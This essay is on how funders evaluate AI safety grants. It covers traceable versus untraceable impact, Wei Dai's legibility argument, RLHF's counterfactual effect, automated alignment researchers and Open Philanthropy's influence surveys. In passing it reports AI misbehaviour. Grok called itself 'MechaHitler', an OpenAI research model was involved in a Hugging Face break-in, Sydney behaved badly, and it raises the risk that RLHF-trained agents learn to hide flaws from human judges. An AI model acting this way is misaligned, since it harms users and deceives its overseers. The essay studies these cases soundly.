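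Automated scoring could eventually make funders more tempted to rely on counts. In June 2025, Manifund's *The Fox Says* introduced Manival, a tool that uses a large language model to evaluate grants. A model that relies on what it can find online could miss work that left no record there, as Sempere's searches could, and someone would need to follow up in the same way.

### Do the reviews change decisions?

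This matters to the argument only if retrospective judgements affect later grants. The strongest direct evidence that they do comes from the Long-Term Future Fund manager who described the disappointing evaluations. The manager was no longer keen to fund speculative advocacy, partly because progress reports on such grants had rarely described much success, but admitted that the fund had made only a few of them. A few reports on work whose effects are hard to see had therefore made a grantmaker less willing to fund more of it. This is the effect described in the third premise, although the manager also thought that better opportunities had appeared elsewhere.

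Open Philanthropy's remark about the Center's lobbying record is a second case. Alexander also drew lessons for later rounds. He decided he should have taken his doubts more seriously whenever he couldn't see how a clever idea would eventually lead to results, though he acknowledged that some of those projects might have done good he couldn't measure.

There is little evidence beyond these cases. Sempere shared his full assessments with some of the fund's managers, and a few told him the assessments were somewhat useful, but he doesn't report any grant that changed as a result. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, commented on Manifund that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations, and he helped fund a project to produce more.

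Most formal scores in the field are predictions about applications rather than assessments of finished work. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund rated each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average exceeded a threshold, which rose over time from about 2 to 2.9. One manager had suggested rating projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too difficult to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses.

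Informal judgement may have the same bias, but it leaves no scores to check. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor admits that a fear of looking "dumb publicly" in front of professional peers influenced them. Such a fear could push people towards grants that are easy to defend. However, the regrantor valued the pressure as a reason to think harder, and was choosing among projects that did not already have social approval.

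## Whether traceable work would have happened anyway

When everyone can see that work needs doing, a grant for it is easy to defend, but other people probably want to do it too. Work is replaceable if someone else would have done it at about the same time. Suppose a technique prevents 10 units of harm a year once companies adopt it. Its inventors prevented 20 units if they were two years ahead of everyone else, but only about 0.8 if they were a month ahead. A reviewer would find the same paper and the same adoption in both cases. Traceable work can therefore score too high even if evaluators fully count the effects of training and ideas.

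### Wei Dai's argument

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, goes further and argues that some work on well-understood problems may do harm. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) sorts problems by whether company leaders and policymakers understand them, though he admits that this is a spectrum. His argument has four steps.

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
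2. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle, so it brings deployment forward.
3. Obscure problems don't hold up deployment, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
4. Work on legible problems therefore has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and work on obscure problems is worth much more, other things being equal.

On this view, explaining an obscure problem to leaders is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution. Wei Dai also thinks explaining the problem is more promising than solving it, since a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

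Suppose companies will deploy a powerful AI once they solve the last problem their leaders understand, which they expect to do in 2030. An obscure problem will take until 2031, so the AI will run for a year with that problem unsolved. Solving the understood problem a year early would double this dangerous period by moving deployment to 2029. Solving the obscure problem a year early would eliminate it, as would persuading leaders to wait until 2031.

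But the first researcher lengthens the dangerous period only if nobody else would have solved the understood problem by 2029. If somebody else would have, her work made no difference. The more replaceable a project was, the closer its value is to zero, and the less harm it could have done in the way Wei Dai describes. So an evaluator shouldn't mark a project down in full both for being replaceable and for doing that harm.

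### Legible problems and legible impact

Wei Dai's claim is about which problems people work on, while retrospective scores depend on whether anyone can trace the results. For example, a researcher might study how AI advisers could slowly lead officials into bad reasoning, a danger few executives have considered. If an AI company adopts her test for it and credits her paper, her influence is traceable. A biologist might spend years talking privately with engineers about how terrorists could misuse chatbots, a problem executives understand. Even if the engineers become more careful as a result, nobody can trace the biologist's influence.

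Wei Dai's argument favours the researcher over the biologist, and so would a retrospective score. In this case, legibility bias would lead a funder to the choice he recommends. His argument supports the case against scoring only if work on obscure problems also tends to produce untraceable results. He expects problems that are obscure to leaders to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected, which makes some overlap likely. Hindsight may add to this overlap, because once leaders understand a problem, a reviewer may assume that it was always obvious and that the people who first explained it were replaceable.

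Wei Dai's examples of problems legible to AI companies include a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons or expresses a desire to cause human extinction. He was reluctant to give examples of obscure problems because he thought most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them. After many requests he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list that includes the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own and dangers from the interaction between humans and AI. One commenter on the original post suspected that many such problems are neglected for good reason. If legibility is a fairly good guide to importance, Wei Dai's advice would move scarce researchers away from urgent work.

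### Whether leaders wait

Several commenters doubted that leaders hold back an AI because of problems they understand. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge also supports their doubts. However, OpenAI deactivated the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, though only after the damage was done.

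Wei Dai replied that the argument still works if it covers only problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". This narrows the argument considerably, because many well-understood problems don't delay deployment, and work on those is useful without making dangerous AI arrive sooner. One commenter gave the example of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted the post. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a flawed model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. Without Carlsmith's work, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

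The objection also weakens Wei Dai's positive advice. If leaders deploy AI despite problems they understand, explaining an obscure problem won't make them wait either. Explaining it could still attract researchers, but would no longer be almost as good as solving it.

### Prerequisites and audiences

Wei Dai anticipates another reply, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on obscure ones. For example, researchers may need practice with today's models before they can align AI systems whose work humans can't check. Wei Dai would question how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and ask whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

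In response to the phrase "other things being equal", a commenter argued that problems tend to become easier to work on as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them in real systems and test solutions. So the best time to work on a danger may be when it has just become legible, even though more people will be working on it by then.

Legibility also depends on the audience. Some experts find it obvious that people could gradually lose control of society to AI systems that follow instructions, while others think that solving alignment would prevent this. Outsiders may also understand only part of a problem, and working on it may help them understand the rest. Research on a legible problem can even delay deployment. If attackers keep defeating every published defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), the results strengthen the case for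 caution.

One reader thought the whole argument applied the replaceability reasoning that effective altruists already use, and pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a company that is about to build transformative AI and is handling alignment as intelligently as it can, and asks what research today would improve its plan. On this view, people disagree mostly about which problems companies will recognise in time. That fairly describes much of the dispute, but ordinary replaceability reasoning gives no reason to think that solving a problem does harm. Also, not everyone expects the field's problems to be solved by default. The first thesis of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own".

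### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a hard case for all these views. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The technique's development is unusually easy to trace. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and published early results with colleagues. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team completed its first project in 2019. Other staff then began to use RLHF in products, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

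In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly by arguing that somebody would have done it anyway, because commercial developers would have had more and more reason to use human feedback as their models improved. He "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

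A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. They estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of its success. No other company focused on capabilities had set up the same kind of training, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, conversational and built on a better model. He expected training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

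He also named a likely replacement, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he thought would have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercialisation. If everyone who could have replaced Christiano was part of the same movement, the work still depended on that movement, even though it didn't depend on him. A funder who supported several such people could therefore find that no single grant made a difference, even though the grants together changed the outcome.

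Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a test soon afterwards. It behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it poorly.

Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

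They also disagreed about whether an earlier arrival was good. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and would make regulation harder. Others worry that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, and bad behaviour doesn't always look bad. Christiano argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures or build better ones. He also thought that holding back useful AI would lead people to underestimate it and make later change more abrupt. But he conceded that much of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of the time. He had underestimated the model size this research needed by a factor of about 100, so researchers could arguably have waited.

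In a simple model, if RLHF arrived $d$ weeks earlier than it otherwise would have, and each extra week brought $b$ units of good and $h$ units of harm, its impact was $d(b-h)$. The number of products that use RLHF doesn't appear in the formula. A reviewer who scored RLHF by its adoption would give it the highest score without knowing how large $d$ was or whether $b$ was greater than $h$.

### When AI can do the research

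Christiano and his critic argued about which people might have done the work instead, but AI agents are now possible replacements too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small open models and shared their results.

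Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method was scored on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. In all ten cases, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

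For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the literature review and the computers for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200.

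The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates how good it is. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. But when new groups of agents started from the human ideas, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues did not study replaceability, but it is reasonable to infer that cheap AI labour makes new work on problems with good benchmarks more replaceable. If a company can find a decent method in two days, a researcher who publishes one has probably made it available only slightly sooner. By the same reasoning, cheap AI labour makes the benchmark itself more valuable, because the agents can't start without one. Benchmarks are highly traceable, so traceable work isn't always the work that AI replaces.

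Other research may be hard to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Human judgement is systematically unreliable on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about a more advanced one, combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions, or choosing which research directions deserve resources, as grantmakers do. Training agents to win human approval on these tasks could teach them to make mistakes that people don't notice. Human work on fuzzy problems is therefore hard to replace with equally good work, though a company might still use agents whose work only looks as good.

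Cheap agents don't make older research less valuable. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent built on an approach human researchers published in 2023. That approach may deserve a high score, because the alternative at the time was waiting for someone else to find it. Today, the alternative to funding a similar technique is running agents that cost $4 an hour, so a funder who relied on the old score would expect too much of the new grant.

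## The case for demanding traceable results

If a funder accepts that scores miss much of what training and ideas achieve, it might start crediting such work with effects that nobody has found. Overlooking good work does harm, but believing everyone who claims an invisible influence could easily make the funder's grants worse.

### Guessing which projects work

People who want measurable results often start from how badly experts guess. An early contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing against speculative causes such as preventing human extinction, pointed to a quiz that asks which of eight social programmes worked. Hardly anyone does well. Careful calculations can also be far off. One put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, until GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, found five errors in the spreadsheet and the figure rose to $326.43. If mistakes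 that large occur in a field with randomised trials, the contributor argued, estimates in a field without them deserve little trust. (The same person later went on to run an AI policy institute.)

Another contributor thought such quizzes make people look worse at guessing than they are, because evaluators mostly test programmes whose effects are in doubt. Nobody runs a trial on whether biology lessons teach children biology, for example. That is a fair point, but few AI safety grants are as likely to work as a biology lesson.

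Some evidence comes from AI research itself. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 specialists in language processing to predict which of two published ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, on topics that included alignment, and the majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Even the best performer on each topic, picked with hindsight, averaged only 60 per cent. The specialists agreed with their own group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had tossed coins.

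Without special training, the language model GPT-4.1 performed close to chance. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up papers, it got 64.4 per cent of the same pairs right, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. This is probably the best argument for keeping records of what worked, because the records improved predictions where the specialists' experience apparently hadn't.

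However, the specialists judged only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could be from about 34 to 64 per cent, and Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs. The two ideas in each pair also had the same measurable goal. The specialists did not compare a defence against jailbreaks with a fellowship, and no one has 6,000 scored fellowships to train a model on. The study therefore supports using results to choose between similar projects much more than it supports choosing techniques over training.

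An animal advocate on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a different reason to measure results. Charities that help people can ask those people what they need, or let them run the organisation. Animal charities can't do this with chickens, so they have to rely on measured outcomes, or money will go to whoever is good at networking. AI safety has a similar problem, because people who are spared a catastrophe won't know whose work prevented it. But the advocate also wants better measures of public attitudes and of the movement's long-term strength, so this isn't an argument for counting only policy wins.

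*The Allure of the Measurable*, another Forum post, argues that measurement can mislead donors. They can count the malaria cases that bednets prevent. Improving a country's health system might prevent both malaria and the next disease, but would never produce such a clean number. An Open Philanthropy employee who works on AI replied that their field can't rely heavily on measurement, because it has no long history of similar work to study. Funders there have to use judgement, even if it is poor. Deciding to fund only measurable work also relies on judgement, because a funder has no measurements to show that the unmeasurable work was worth less.

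### Claims that cost nothing to make

An advocate who promises to pass a bill can fail in public, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that an advocate who promises to improve the way people think about AI has failed. In *Eli's shortform feed*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, Eli suspects that some people find this comfortable. Building a successful dating app or adding 10 per cent to a city's housing sounds less ambitious than reducing the risk of human extinction, but is scarier to attempt because everyone can see whether it worked.

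If a funder rewards claims that nobody can check, weak projects have a strong incentive to make them. Economists call the result adverse selection. Suppose 20 strong training programmes are worth 10 units each and 20 weak ones are worth nothing. They all describe their influence in the same terms, so the funder can't tell them apart and pays each the average value, 5. A strong programme costs 4 to run, because its staff have other job offers, and a weak one costs 1, so all 40 apply.

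Word spreads that the money is easy to get, and the next year there are 60 weak programmes. The average value falls to 200 ÷ 80, or 2.5, and the funder cuts its payments to match. The strong programmes can't cover their costs and drop out. The funder is left with 60 programmes that claim to be influential but achieve nothing.

Now suppose the funder had asked for evidence that 80 per cent of strong programmes could supply but only 10 per cent of weak ones. In the second year, 16 strong programmes and 6 weak ones would have qualified, with an average value of about 7.3. Four strong programmes would have lost their funding.

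The evidence only has to be easier for strong programmes to provide than for weak ones, even if it doesn't trace the programme's final effects. Attendance figures probably wouldn't meet this requirement, since a weak fellowship can also fill its places by offering free accommodation. If 40 per cent of each group had passed, the average would still have been 2.5, even though the funder had turned away 12 strong programmes.

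Real funders are better placed than the one in the example. They often know applicants personally, and many people in AI safety would take a low salary rather than give up the work. But weak applicants rejected by one funder can turn to another. One grantmaker warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that if a well-known project has no funding, other funders have quite possibly looked at it and said no, sometimes for reasons they can't share. A funder known for believing in impact that can't be traced would see many of these projects.

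Funders make unverifiable claims too. Hoffman (2017), in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, describes a three-year-old who was supposed to earn stickers for good behaviour but covered her chart with them herself. Hoffman thought GiveWell was doing something similar when it measured its impact by website visits and money given on its advice, because both depend on how much people trust it. GiveWell's total for money given still included more than $2 million for VillageReach, a health charity working in Mozambique, although GiveWell had begun to doubt its original estimate that the charity could save a life for $1,000.

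Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and moved into more speculative grants. Hoffman wrote that its estimate of its own effectiveness rose as it did so, although it had no record of actual benefits to support the higher estimate. A reader objected that a funder that switches to projects with higher expected value should think it has become more effective. Hoffman agreed that the estimate should rise somewhat, but pointed out that it would also rise if the funder had become more gullible. A funder's forecast therefore can't count towards its track record until someone checks it against what happened.

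The Long-Term Future Fund drew a similar complaint over a $100,000 grant for a video game. In a discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, someone at the fund told donors who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour to stick to global health charities, but added that those donations would probably do several orders of magnitude less good. That may be true, but it is the kind of estimate Hoffman thought funders should not cite as an achievement.

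Hoffman wanted funders to wait for audited results before giving more. He admitted that this would slow down good programmes, but thought that otherwise most money would go to worthless ones. Audits would discourage many weak applicants, because they can establish whether a fellowship ran as planned and whether its organisers' forecasts came true. But a funder that pays only for audited effects would still underpay for training, since an audit can't establish whether the fellows became wiser.

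### Harm that nobody traces

An evaluator who raises a course's score from 2 to 10 to allow for a low capture rate is crediting it with 8 units of value that nobody saw. This assumes that the hidden effects are good. If they are equally likely to be 8 units of harm, they add nothing on average, and the best estimate is still 2. If there is a 75 per cent chance that they are good, the best estimate is 6.

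AI safety work could do diffuse harm in several ways. A course might give talented engineers skills and contacts that they use to speed up AI development. Warning people about AI could also have side effects, because language models learn from text that people publish. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

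So thousands of essays about treacherous AI could make real AI systems slightly more treacherous, and no reviewer would ever trace the effect to a particular essay. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and added large numbers of synthetic documents. The same essays may also have persuaded engineers to be more careful, which could easily matter more.

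Traceable work has hidden effects too. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020) argued in a talk that we can't get evidence about most of what we ought to care about, and if she is right, that applies to techniques as much as to courses. Christiano and his critic could both see that companies had adopted human feedback, but they disagreed about whether its wider effects were good. Still, if hidden effects are as likely to be bad as good, a technique with 6 units of visible benefit is a better bet than a course with 2. A defender of the course needs a reason to think its hidden effects are mostly good, and the organisers' intentions are only a weak one.

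### Five years before training pays off

Some effects might arrive too late to help. Suppose the earlier technique, worth 6 units, helps immediately, while the training programme, worth 10, delivers all its benefits five years after the grant, in late 2031. Suppose also that those benefits are lost if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) comes first. The programme's expected value is then 10 units multiplied by the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by late 2031, so it beats the technique only if that chance is above 60 per cent.

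Forecasters disagree about this chance. The AI Futures Project expects rapid progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

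The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives a much slower forecast. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at almost all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

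The table treats each milestone as the deadline for the training programme. It assumes that Halstead's probability rises steadily between his two dates. It also multiplies the experts' two sets of probabilities together, which gives only an approximate result.

| | Halstead, AI Futures Project | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated coder | AGI |
| Chance it arrives | 60% by 2030, 80% by 2035 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
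| Chance it has not arrived by late 2031 | about 33% | over 80% |
| Value of the training programme | about 3 | over 8 |
| Value of the technique | 6 | 6 |

On Halstead's forecast the technique is worth almost twice as much as the programme, and on the experts' forecast the programme wins.

The two milestones aren't equivalent, and an automated coder would probably arrive well before AGI. But the ranking stays the same if we use the fast forecasters' date for superintelligence, a later milestone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the forecasters' model has a median date of mid-2030, which makes the programme worth less than 5. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently AI systems design experiments, and calculated that the median would move to late 2028 if the recent trend on their test applied to real AI research. Their test may overstate progress, since they chose tasks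 with quick feedback and easily verified results.

The experts may have been too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80 per cent reliable at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. However, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, so a government slowdown would make its dates too early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that none of them seem especially reliable. A funder who gave the two forecasts in the table equal weight would value the programme at between 5.6 and 6.6, about the same as the technique.

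This argument is about slow work, and some slow work is traceable. Private conversations, which are hard to trace, can change an engineer's mind in an afternoon, while the campaign for American health care reform took decades to produce a traceable result, a law. Training can also pay off in stages. If half the programme's value arrives in the first year, before any milestone, and the other half in late 2031, the programme is worth 5 plus a third of 5, or about 6.7. That is more than the technique is worth, even on Halstead's forecast.

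### Measurable progress on the wrong problem

All of these arguments are weaker if the measurable work addresses a problem that hardly matters. Suppose one research team eliminates 90 per cent of a danger that makes up 1 per cent of the total risk from AI, and another eliminates 5 per cent of a danger that makes up half of it. The first team has reduced total risk by 0.9 per cent and the second by 2.5 per cent, although the first has far more to show a reviewer. A commenter who disagreed with Eli described such work as an effort to "rearrange deck chairs under the streetlight". (In the old joke, a drunk looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.)

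*What's the deal with evals* suggests that something like this explains why funders support so many evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or how they behave. A funder can point to a finished test, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may not change any policy. The post presents this as speculation about funders' motives. A good test can also be valuable for reasons unrelated to how easily a funder can point to it.

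Eli replied to a similar objection with an example from the mathematician Richard Hamming. Anti-gravity would be enormously useful, but nobody knows how to work on it, so in practice it isn't an important problem. Some of the largest problems in AI safety may be like this if almost nobody can do honest work on them without feedback. In the numerical example, the second team's 5 per cent is the figure that no one could verify, and if the true figure is 1 per cent, the first team did more good.

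Another commenter disagreed that feedback on such problems is so scarce. Researchers can propose a way to align AI, try to break it and look for a general lesson in how it failed. This takes effort and expertise, and an outsider may not be able to follow it, but it exposes bad ideas. Someone else noticed that people often drift into pointless work by replacing a goal they care about with one they can track, though Eli recommends the same swap as a way to avoid pointless work.

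### When to discount untraceable work

If a thorough search, such as interviews with 50 former fellows, finds no effects, a funder is justified in discounting the fellowship heavily. The same finding doesn't justify a heavy discount if the fellowship is only a year old, because it could hardly have led to a law or a product yet. A funder should also be suspicious if the organisers refuse to allow interviews, since the organisers of a strong programme would have little to lose from them.

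Some discounts are justified even if the organisers cooperate fully. A funder who expects transformative AI by 2030 should give little credit for benefits due in 2031. A funder who thinks there is a serious chance that graduates will speed up AI development should subtract the expected harm. The same discounts apply to a technique that companies won't be able to use until 2031, or that might make AI more dangerous.

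However, it is a mistake to discount for the same doubt twice. Suppose a funder has already cut its estimate of a course's value from 10 to 6 to allow for delay, possible harm and the chance that it achieved nothing. If a colleague then takes off another 40 per cent because the course's impact is "hard to verify", the estimate falls to 3.6 and the course ranks below a technique worth 5, even though nobody has learned anything new about either.

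## Measuring influence on people and ideas

A funder can ask the people a course was meant to influence whether it did, rather than write the course off or take its organisers' word. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did this on a large scale in 2020. Its staff asked people doing longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future, what had led them to it. Many of them worked on risks from advanced AI or on preventing catastrophic pandemics. Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose explains that the staff hoped the answers would improve their grants.

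### Choosing and weighting the respondents

People could take part only by invitation. Advisers in fields such as AI safety research and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they thought would do a lot of good. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person being barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200, and 217 replied, even though the questionnaire probably took about three hours. Of those who replied, 61 per cent had studied at a university that Open Philanthropy ranked among the world's top 15.

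Advisers then gave each respondent a weight, which was a numerical estimate of the value of their career. Two people with a weight of 50 together count as much as one with a weight of 100. One adviser weighted all 217 respondents, others entered their own numbers where they disagreed, and the staff averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger.

Weighting respondents makes sense if a workshop that helps one outstanding researcher can do more good than one that helps five average ones. But the advisers tended to give higher weights to people who had been in the field longer and had had time to do impressive things. The weights could therefore reintroduce legibility bias, because someone whose best work was private advice would find it harder to impress an adviser. Leaving out the 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights, whom the staff generally knew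 least about, made little difference to the results. That is reassuring about those respondents, but it doesn't show that the highest weights were right.

### Four metrics

Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and then to pick the four most important factors. Later, respondents rated 34 "influences" (organisations, written works and places for discussion) and picked the three that had helped them most. The staff turned the answers into four metrics.

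| Metric | How the staff calculated it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | An item's share of all the factors that respondents picked as their most important | Even popular items got few listings, so luck matters |
| Free-text mentions | Share of respondents who mentioned the item in their open answers | A passing mention counts as much as a life-changing one |
| Impact points | An influence's share of the points from all the ratings | The list may prompt people, and the point values are debatable |
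| Top influences | An influence's share of the picks from the list | The list may prompt people, and smaller effects don't count |

The first two metrics also cover specific people, such as a friend or mentor. The staff had to use judgement for some answers. If someone credited a coaching session at 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, they usually split the listing equally between the organisation and the coach.

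For impact points, "slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with the same values below zero for "hindered". Respondents could use each of the strongest ratings only three times. They could also tick more than one box for the same influence, in which case the staff took the average. Suppose a respondent thinks a forum taught her useful things but also wasted her evenings, so she ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped". Her score for the forum is

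$$\frac{-1+3}{2}=1$$

She therefore gives the forum the same score as someone who ticked only "slightly helped". If her weight is 50, she adds 50 points to the forum's weighted total. Its organisers would presumably like to know that the forum both helped and hindered her, but they can't tell this from the total.

The choice of metric can decide which influence ranks higher. Suppose a blog slightly helped twelve people, worth 1 point each, and a workshop helped one person a lot, worth 10 points. The blog ranks higher on impact points (12 to 10) and on mentions (12 to 1). But the workshop ranks higher on top-influence picks if the person it helped picks it and nobody picks the blog. The workshop would also rank higher on impact points if "helped a lot" were worth 15 points, or if the person it helped had a weight of 200 and the blog's readers had weights of 20 each (2,000 points to 240).

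### What the respondents credited

The open question produced 867 listings of top factors. Only about 38 per cent were specific people or the kinds of organisations, works and forums that Open Philanthropy tracked. The other 62 per cent included factors that no funder could have provided, such as "my mom", a supportive family and an open-minded temperament.

Some of that 62 per cent did come from the movement that Open Philanthropy was funding. About 11 per cent of all listings were answers such as "EA community" (EA stands for effective altruism) or conversations with unnamed members of it. Since 45 to 50 per cent of all listings were clearly related to the movement or its ideas, nearly a quarter of the credit people gave it had no particular recipient. This rare measurement of diffuse influence is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out influence that respondents had forgotten.

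Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest. On impact points, the best performers got about 40 times as many as the worst, and no influence got more than 10 per cent of the total. If all 34 influences had scored equally, each would have got about 3 per cent. The scale may explain part of this narrow spread. Someone who owes her whole career to one course can give it only ten times as many points as a blog that helped her slightly. The other three metrics leave even less room to show such differences, because a mention or a listing counts only once.

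The scores also ignore cost. If an organisation that spends $8 million a year gets 8 per cent of the points and a forum that spends $500,000 gets 2 per cent, the forum gets four times as many points per dollar. A funder deciding where to put the next grant would need that comparison more than the published ranking.

Rankings changed a good deal depending on whether people answered freely or worked from the list. On the weighted metrics, local and student groups came first or joint first when people answered freely, but fourth or seventh with the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. Its staff suspect that some people reported whether they liked an organisation rather than whether it had helped them. The list may also have reminded people of real help they had forgotten, so neither ranking is clearly right. The staff looked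 closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by picking a top influence from the list over one they had earlier called a top factor.

The staff acknowledged other problems. OpenAI did much better on the weighted metrics because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. A good job increases what a person can achieve, but this result mostly shows that people the advisers admired worked at OpenAI, and it doesn't show that OpenAI brought them into the field. The staff also advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking, because respondents knew that a funder would read their answers with their names attached, and some may have credited it for organisations it funded. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked at organisations on the list.

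A more serious limitation is that the data are, as Rose describes them, mainly success stories. Someone who was put off by a student group and took up an unrelated career would not have been invited to the survey, so the low number of "hindered" ratings is weak evidence of how many people the groups drove away. Most of the recorded influence also dates from 2015 to 2018, because respondents typically needed several years to become well known to the advisers.

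Open Philanthropy's staff recommend giving the four metrics about equal weight, which should reduce the effect of any one metric's quirks. But all four rely on the same people's memories, so averaging them can't account for influences those people didn't remember or for people who weren't asked.

### Later surveys

Coefficient Giving's staff ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. Asya, a member of the capacity-building team, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Without being prompted, 60 per cent of respondents included in their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and the movement's conferences (12 per cent). Asya uses the results to argue that more people should do capacity-building work.

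Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS was still new in 2023, and it is now one of the team's biggest grantees. A funder who had allocated money by that year's answers would have given MATS no more than the Atlas Fellowship, which six people also named.

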